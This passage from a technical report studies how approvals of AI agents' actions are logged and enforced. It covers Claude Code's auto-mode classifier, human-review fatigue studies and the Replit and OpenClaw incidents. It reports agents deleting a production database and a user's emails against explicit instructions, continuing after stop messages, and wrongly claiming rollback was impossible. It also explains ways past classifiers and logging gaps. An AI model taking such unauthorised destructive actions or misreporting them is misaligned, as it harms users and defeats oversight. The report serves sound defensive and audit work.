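- The contextual surface holds the agent's dealings with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries.

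For the deletion, the operational surface would contain the shell call, and the cognitive surface might contain a stated plan to clear the project's cache. That plan would help explain the mistake but wouldn't prove what ran. The contextual surface would probably be empty, because AgentTrace fills it mainly by modifying common Python libraries inside the agent's process, and `rm` is a separate program.

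AgentTrace sends contextual events mainly to OpenTelemetry, and keeping a local copy is optional, so a crash can still lose them. It also lets the agent continue when logging fails. This makes the agent more reliable, but the agent can then act with no record at all, and an operator with strict audit requirements might prefer it to stop. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements of it, and they don't test whether the logs help people find faults.

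### Recording who allowed a call

Neither the `invoke_agent` span nor the `execute_tool` span has a standard attribute for approval, so a harness that asks permission can either add its own field or leave the decision out. If the `execute_tool` span opens before the harness asks, a ten-minute wait for an answer looks like a slow command, and if it opens after the answer, a refused call leaves no span.

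Claude Code exports permission decisions as separate events, alongside user prompts, tool results and errors, according to OpenObserve, a maker of log-storage software. Anthropic documents the fields of the `tool_decision` event for Claude Cowork, a related agent for office work. Claude Code's event has the same name. The fields include the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, the decision (`accept` or `reject`) and its source, which can be `config`, `hook` (a program that the operator sets to run at certain points in the loop), `user_permanent`, `user_temporary`, `user_abort` or `user_reject`.

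The source matters to anyone reading the log later because `accept` alone doesn't show whether a rule or a person allowed the call. An `accept` from `config` means that a rule let the call through, perhaps without anyone looking at it, while one from `user_temporary` suggests that a person allowed it on that occasion.

The fields specific to this event don't include the command or what the person saw on screen. If someone had approved the deletion, the event would show only that they accepted a shell call at 08:00. The tool-result event repeats the decision, but in Claude Code it includes the detailed parameters only if the operator has turned them on. Even with both events, an investigator couldn't tell whether the prompt displayed `$TARGET` or only a description of the task.

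Codex's `codex.tool_decision` event similarly separates approval by a configured policy from approval by the user, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan argues that an organisation can use these events to prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or a human click. That claim is too strong, because the log includes only commands that went through Codex and whose records reached the store, so an unapproved command could run without appearing in it.

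### Where the finding about missing approvals comes from

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that when researchers replayed existing agent runs, "the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps". The finding comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), who studied recordings published with three safety benchmarks (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge). They ran no agents and examined no production logs, so their finding does not cover the logs that companies keep.

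Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know whether software could enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions. They wrote five rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

In words, any destructive action *a* must come after an approval of *a*. The other rules require the same for turning off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings or devices. A program called MonPoly then checked the STAC recordings for violations.

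In one STAC recording, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The rule did not flag the deletion because a confirmation came before it. But the researchers' software had inferred the approval from the tool's name, which is weak evidence that a person agreed. An early version also treated `ack` as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

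AgentDojo's recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, legitimate or not. They caught 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same results. The recordings also had no timestamps, so the researchers couldn't use them to check rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

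The finding is therefore solid for these benchmarks, but only part of it applies to OpenTelemetry. Every span has a start and end time, and Shah and Kathrotia themselves list timestamps among OpenTelemetry's features. The standard conventions do lack approvals, although products such as Claude Code and Codex add their own approval records.

Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment gives some idea of what the gap costs. They built 240 multi-step runs, half of them with deliberate faults, such as an agent reusing an old approval after the harness had rolled back its work. Then they compared how well checks worked on three kinds of record:

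| Record | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for agents | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's fuller records | 98.3% | 0% |

The fuller records include approvals, how many times the agent has used each one, and where each piece of information came from. Their near-perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers chose faults that those fields would expose. The false alarms on OpenTelemetry spans are more informative, because they arose when the checks could not tell approved actions from unapproved ones. Storing the extra information took little space or time. Records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one and running the simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of record. Checks that need a language model would take much longer.

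Extra fields help only if an attacker can't fill them in. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule about where information, such as the name of the person an agent was about to pay, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this, with no loss of detection, by requiring the information to come from an actual lookup by the agent.

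### Recording delegated authority across tools

Approvals usually cover single calls, but people tend to give an agent a whole job and let it work across several services. Mishra and Sharad (2026), who work at Splunk, a Cisco company that makes log-search software, call this grant of authority a delegation. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, they argue that ordinary logs can't reliably show which actions belonged to which job.

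In one example, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, within a short time. Each of the five actions has a different trace identifier. An investigator could group them by time and find one job, by tool and find two, or by trace and find five. A formal proof supports the argument, but it assumes that nothing in the log depends on the delegation. Real logs often contain clues, such as a document's title, so an investigator may do better than the proof suggests.

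Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway between the agent and its tools. When a person or service starts a job, the gateway creates a delegation identifier, ties it to their authenticated account, and attaches it to every tool call made for that job. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the new delegation stores a link to the original. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into common verbs such as "read", "write" and "share", so one search can cover several services. When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown, which distinguishes it from a call whose record went missing.

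Suppose a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent opens the sales file and searches the customer database, then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. If the records of these steps share an identifier, a reviewer can see that the last two were part of the sales job and that the agent went well beyond the request. The records don't show whether the user wanted this, the agent made a mistake, or someone planted instructions in a file.

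In a small trial with about 70,000 events, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, though Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at production scale. By their count, typical investigative queries take 1 to 3 steps to write with the gateway and 6 to 14 without it.

Their evidence on accuracy is weaker. They used synthetic data, and the gateway reconstructs every job perfectly by design as long as the calls pass through it, so the experiment could only measure how badly other methods did. Some of those figures belong to one method in the paper's text and to another in its results table. Like any wrapper, the gateway records nothing about calls that bypass it, and Mishra and Sharad leave it to whoever deploys the agent to prevent such calls.

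## Claude Code: permission prompts and how well people review them

Claude Code logs permission decisions, and it originally left most of them to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked by default for approval before every file write and every shell command. The harness enforced confirmation by holding each call until someone answered.

During 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check, arguing that many users were approving them by reflex. It published a lot of data to support the change. The data are directly relevant to how much a person's approval means, but they come from a company defending its own product decision.

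### What the prompt shows

Before running the deletion from the shell example, Claude Code would show the user the command and wait for an answer. For an edit, it would show the name of the file. The user can approve, refuse, or approve with "don't ask again". Anthropic documents another option for shell commands in newer versions, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves later decisions to the automatic check.

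Like Bash's DEBUG trap, the permission prompt can only show the command before expansion. The user sees `rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache` and can't tell that it will delete `/cache`.

### How the prompts became optional

Users have long had ways to reduce the number of prompts. An allow rule lets matching commands run without asking. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` covers only the command that runs a project's tests. `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts with `python`, which permits almost everything because a Python program can delete files or start a shell. Users can also start Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic recommends this only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host machine.

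In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an optional auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another default. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or the API still had to opt in at that point, but current versions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

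The other modes remain available, and users can switch between them during a session:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (the original default) | Reading files in the project and read-only shell commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the project folder | The user decides |
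| Plan | Exploration, with the classifier checking shell commands where auto mode is available | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, most edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier allows | The classifier blocks them |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode would allow, plus actions the user's rules approve | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder, still bring up a prompt or a refusal |

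### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code takes a tool call through these steps, with some exceptions for sensitive files and settings:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
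2. It allows read-only actions and file edits in the project folder, where version control usually lets the user review and undo changes.
3. It sends most other calls to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which usually tries another approach or asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the classifier's input, which includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could use them to argue that a dangerous action was safe. It also removes tool outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier loses some context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the input doesn't show whether that name came from a search or the agent made it up.

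The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than spotting a destructive command. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own machine, so auto mode would block the deletion.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasoned at length only about calls the quick pass had flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer review cut this to 0.4%.

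The cache deletion would probably trigger two of these safeguards. By default, the classifier blocks a forced recursive deletion if the target is a variable that nobody has set in the conversation. The documented example is `rm -rf "$VAR"`, and the classifier would probably treat `"$TARGET"/cache` the same way. The agent can clear the block by writing out the real path, here `rm -rf /cache`. But Claude Code treats every folder at the top level of the file system as a critical path, and in the terminal it asks the user before deleting one, even in auto mode. The user now sees `/cache`, which is far more useful than the original prompt. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. Anthropic warns that the critical-path check can miss some commands, so it doesn't replace limits set by the operating system.

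If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

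A user can also type a restriction such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions even if the standard rules allow them. The restriction exists only in the conversation, so unlike a deny rule, it can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation.

Auto mode's records are only partly useful to someone investigating later. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for the user, but in most sessions the only reason given is the name of a rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The classifier's standard rules require it to block attempts to disable logging or write to Claude Code's stored session transcripts, which gives the underlying evidence some protection.

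### What approval rates can show

Anthropic made the change mainly because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine approval requests. In March it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if only one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Claude Code's permission events don't settle whether reviewers are fatigued either, because they record an approval the same way whether or not the person read the command.

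Anthropic's more suggestive comparison is with plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They evidently push back when Claude Code gives them something substantial to judge, but that doesn't show they are good at finding risks in a plan. They may reject one because they prefer a different design or want one more detail added, and the refusal option, "No, keep planning", is closer to asking for a second draft than to stopping something dangerous.

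Approving a plan is also a much larger decision than approving a command. The standard approval option puts the session into auto mode, so the user may not review anything else before the work is finished. The plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and the agent may depart from it. Users who want to check each edit can choose "Yes, manually approve edits" instead.

Settings data also suggest that users found the prompts burdensome. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. On the first reading, about 48% of users had a rule that let almost anything through, and on the second, about 24% did. A quarter of interactive sessions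 started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

By mid-2026, a large share of the commands that Manual mode was meant to show a person were probably running without anyone seeing them, because users had written rules that allowed them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto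 mode classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already seen 50 or more prompts. Session length did not affect the classifier.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The more serious doubts concern how well the experiment represents ordinary work:

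- The testers had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose unsaved work or customer database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, so the bias could go either way.
- Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose when to show the command. If testers who clicked through quickly also got through more prompts, some of the fall would reflect who they were and not how tired they had become.
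- The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command and got no work done.
- Anthropic commissioned the study and published the result in a product announcement, without listing the commands. Outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

None of this makes it likely that typical users catch most dangerous commands. Even the early group, which had the least reason to be tired, approved more than four in five of them. This is good evidence that clicking through prompts offers little protection, but the exact percentages may not apply to developers working on their own code.

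### Would a person and a classifier together do better?

One natural response is to keep both checks. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
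| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester's refusal or a classifier's block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but 76 points more than the testers alone.

The testers contributed so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked more ordinary to people.

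This calculation applies to people who refuse about one dangerous command in seven, so it does not show that careful review is useless. If reviewers had caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the combined rate would have been 94.5%. The testers also lacked the advantages that a person can have over a classifier in real work, such as knowing that a database is in use or that a colleague owns a folder.

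Anthropic's March data suggest that such knowledge matters. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic had collected these cases from sessions where the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them at the prompt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a person who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, is better placed than any model to judge that the request doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

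Anthropic therefore described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it again advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### People who know that reviewing is their job

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is an independent, preregistered study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride and answering email. Seven of the actions, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

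Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach while letting through 94.1% of the actions the task required. That is far better than 13.6%, possibly because the session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and supervising the assistant was the whole task. The actions also differed from those in Anthropic's experiment. Buying an unrequested lounge pass is less serious than running a destructive command, and some participants may have wanted the pass. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which may have seemed helpful.

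In a second version, a model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants had fewer prompts to read, yet they blocked slightly less of the overreach, 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance for categories such as spending and deletion. They mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions during the session, and they blocked about 40%. That comparison is less reliable because some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended.

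So fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions here, although 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to set in. Yan's results also show why it matters what the software does after a model flags an action. If it asks the user, protection depends on the user's answer. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks the action instead and tells the agent it was refused. Blocking the flagged actions in Yan's study would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three actions that the task required.

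### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

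These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. These counts are invented, and Anthropic does not publish the real ones.

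Users also chose their own mode in that period, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A session in Manual mode can contain many commands that an allow rule let through without a prompt, and harm from those commands would be weak evidence of how well people read prompts. A model also graded the harm, and a model decided what to allow in auto mode. If both miss the same kinds of action, the grading would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it is too indirect to be strong evidence on its own.

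### How developers describe their own reviewing

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, and a follow-up survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

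About three-quarters of participants said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This would help more with an obviously destructive command than with an ordinary-looking one, such as a call to a Python program.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that without broad approvals, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver described reading nothing and only testing the result.

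These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that care declined more than respondents admit. They recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about agents. Still, unlike approval rates, the interviews show that a person can click "allow" out of habit or hurry, so software that learns from past approvals may treat fatigue as a preference.

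Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The same question arises in Claude Code's auto mode whenever the agent responds to a block by trying something else. The agent receives an instruction from the harness not to work around the block, but whether it has done so depends on its next action and how the classifier judges it. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

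Several interviewees wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 57.9% of survey respondents said they would like audit logs. Just over half of respondents said they already checked the agent's work after it finished, and 69.2% said they followed it as it ran and stepped in when needed.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found a similar pattern in usage data from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

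Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but do it by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving each step. That is plausible, but turning off the prompts may itself explain part of the increase in interruptions, because users can then no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

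Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't show how many, or how often users should have stepped in.

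As with a live shell trace, an interruption usually comes too late to stop a single fast command. Watching is better suited to work where mistakes build up over many steps, such as when an agent pursues the wrong fix.

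## Replit and OpenClaw: instructions to ask first that no software enforced

Claude Code's permission prompts hold an action until someone answers, but if a user only tells an agent to ask first, the pause depends on the model following the instruction. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In February 2026, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw began deleting a user's email after she had told it to wait for her approval.

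### The Replit deletion

Replit's customers build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr's members. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, which is consistent with the rounded figures in Fortune (2025). The agent's claim to have destroyed "months of work" is less credible, because SaaStr describes nine days of building.

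Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes screenshots in which the agent says this rule was in `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions inside the project. SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze on changes impossible to enforce, though Fortune's description of the freeze as "a protective measure" makes it sound like a setting. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to a Register article preserved as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025).

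SaaStr also says that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. In The Register's article, his remark about the warnings follows a description of the agent filling a database with 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about invented data instead.

It is less clear how the agent deleted the records. In the screenshots, it first reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it after Lemkin last logged in. It then said that it "panicked" and ran `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's tables to match the app's code. By that account, the data was already missing when the command ran. It also wrote that Drizzle, the tool behind the command, had detected no changes. It wrote "I destroyed all production data" only later, as Lemkin pressed it to admit its mistakes.

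Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database (the one the live app uses). In the statement Fortune quotes, he doesn't say which command deleted it. A timestamped log of the commands the database received could have shown this, but the evidence in these accounts is chat messages and public posts, and the agent's confession is only a self-report.

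The design fault behind the deletion is better established. The app used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr says its team had not realised. The agent could therefore damage customer records while doing what looked like development work.

According to the agent's own message, Lemkin immediately replied "No" and "Stop", but it was already too late to prevent the deletion. The agent then wrongly told him that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, could not restore the database. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked, and SaaStr confirms that it recovered the data, though it doesn't say whether every record came back.

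Replit's documentation could have corrected the agent. The Stack found that the quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini and instructed it by chat from her phone. Willison (2026), a post on software developer Simon Willison's blog, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She gave this instruction only in the chat, and no software restriction enforced it.

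The agent's shell commands appeared in the chat as it worked, so the chat also served as a live trace. One command included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. Another included an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 PM, wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, and had typed "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03, but the commands continued. She wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

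Yue therefore noticed the problem within minutes at most, far sooner than in many incidents. She was reading a record while there was still mail to save, but she had no working way to act on what she read from where she was.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the posts that Willison reproduces don't give a number or say whether Yue got the messages back. The commands mention the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them.

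Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (the harness's shortening of a long conversation), and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and a small inbox would be less likely to fill the model's context. But this is Yue's own diagnosis, and an investigator would need the text that the model received before and after the compaction to confirm it.

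Compaction also wouldn't explain why her later messages failed. She sent them while the agent was deleting, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. A log of what the harness sent to the model, and when, would show which happened. In either case, an emergency stop should go to the harness, which can end the run without relying on the model to stop.

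In the Replit case there is less reason to suspect a lost instruction. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it quoted the rule from `replit.md`, although it may have reread the file after the deletion. Keeping an instruction in a permanent file protects it from compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it.

### What enforced confirmation requires

For an agent that tidies an inbox, enforced confirmation would go through these steps:

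1. The harness intercepts the request to delete messages before any of it reaches the mail service.
2. It saves the pending call and the agent's progress to permanent storage, outside the conversation. Compaction then can't remove them, and a restart of the computer doesn't lose them.
3. It shows the user the exact arguments, including the account and the messages the agent wants to delete.
4. It waits. If nobody answers, the messages stay where they are.
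5. It records the decision, with the time, the person who made it and what the screen showed.
6. It either runs the saved call or tells the model that the user refused, and the agent continues from there.

Intercepting the right calls can be difficult. Yue's agent worked through shell commands, so a harness that paused only for a tool named `delete_email` would have missed them. Checking commands for dangerous words would help a little, but it would miss deletions made inside a Python program. A more dependable method is to give the agent credentials that can only read mail and put deletion in a separate tool that always pauses for approval. If the agent tries to delete mail any other way, the mail service rejects the request.

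Another weakness of a rule in a prompt is that other text can contradict it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found shared instruction files that loosen human oversight of agents and others that tighten it.

### Approving one action and running another

Even an enforced pause can fail if something changes between the approval and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions it for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, where a short delay can be enough to cause one. For example, a button may move after the agent has decided where to click.

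Approvals make the delay much longer, because a person may take an hour to answer. Suppose the inbox agent asks to delete everything that matches a search for old newsletters. The user looks through the 40 results and approves. By the time the harness runs the search again, a new filter has labelled some of the user's invoices as newsletters, and the agent deletes those too. The log would show an approved search and a matching deletion, although the user never agreed to delete the invoices.

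The harness can prevent this by asking for approval of a fixed list of message identifiers and deleting only those. For a script, it can save a copy when it asks for approval and run that copy, so that any edits the agent makes while the user is reading have no effect. It can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, when it asks and again just before running the script. If the two hashes differ, it should ask again.

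A command that contains `$TARGET` can act on a different folder, even though its text stays the same, if the variable changes while the harness waits for approval. The harness has to fill in such values before it asks, or check them again after approval.

### Repeating work after a pause

Restarting a paused step can cause another kind of error. Software that has to wait for hours often shuts down the running step and starts it again when the answer arrives. LangGraph, a library for building agents, does this with a function called `interrupt`, and its documentation on interrupts describes the risk. Consider this step in Python:

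```
def close_account(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], "We are closing your account.")
    answer = interrupt("Delete this customer's records?")
    if answer == "yes":
        delete_records(state["customer"])
```

On the first run, the step sends the email and reaches `interrupt`. LangGraph saves the agent's state and stops. When the person answers, LangGraph runs the step again from its first line, not from the line where it stopped. The step therefore sends the customer the email a second time before `interrupt` returns the answer and the step continues. A step that charged a credit card before `interrupt` would likewise charge it twice.

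The simplest remedy is to move the email below the pause, or into an earlier step that has already finished and won't run again. If neither is possible, the program can attach a unique identifier to the operation so that the receiving service ignores the repeat request. Engineers call an operation idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Deleting a list of messages by identifier is usually idempotent, but deleting "the 20 oldest messages" is not, because a second run deletes 20 more.

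A restart can also let a command run that the person never approved. If the step calls the model to draft a command and then pauses for approval, restarting it calls the model again, which may draft a different command. The person's "yes" to the first draft then lets the second one run. Saving the drafted command before the pause avoids this.

### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases does the most to prevent another such deletion, because it doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy.

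Replit's software now blocks changes to the structure of the live database until the user approves them. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags changes that could remove data and offers a test on a copy of the production database. The user still has to read the questions, which is harder after many routine approvals. For example, if the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename and drops the column's data if they don't.

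Even with this separation, faulty code written by the agent could delete production records once the user publishes it, because the published app must be able to write to the production database. If the app's owner has also stored a connection to a database from another company, the owner would need to restrict the agent's access there as well.

Replit also made recovery easier. It announced in its changelog of 1 August 2025 that the agent could now read the company's documentation, a change that addresses the false claim about rollback. According to Replit's guide to data recovery, users can return a development database to any checkpoint the agent has created, and a production database to a moment within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, describes a rollback that restores the code and the data together, so the old app doesn't run against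 newer tables.

Replit's changelog of 5 September 2025 introduced planning mode for asking questions and drawing up a list of tasks, with a separate build mode for doing the work. SaaStr had already doubted that planning mode would enforce a code freeze. In April 2026, Replit (2026) announced a fix for a bug that left the mode off, without warning, when a user turned it on after the first message. Until then, those users could wrongly believe that the agent was limited to planning.

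Replit's current guide describes planning as happening "without a separate mode". Users can ask for a plan in ordinary language or type `/plan`, and the guide advises them to tell the agent to wait before implementing it. For changes to the code, as opposed to the live database, users are therefore relying on a written request again.

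## Studies of people checking agents' traces and summaries

When an agent doesn't have to wait for confirmation, people have to catch its mistakes by checking its work as it runs or after it finishes. Most products give them a trace, a summary or both. Researchers can test how well this works by giving people an agent's output with known errors and counting how many they find.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind, each with 12 participants. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. Magentic-UI shows the user a plan before the agent starts, then a text description of each action, a short summary of each group of actions, a live view of the browser and a series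 of screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent must get approval for irreversible actions.

The screenshots in this display record what the browser showed, but the descriptions and summaries are the agent's own account of its work.

### Supervising three jobs at once

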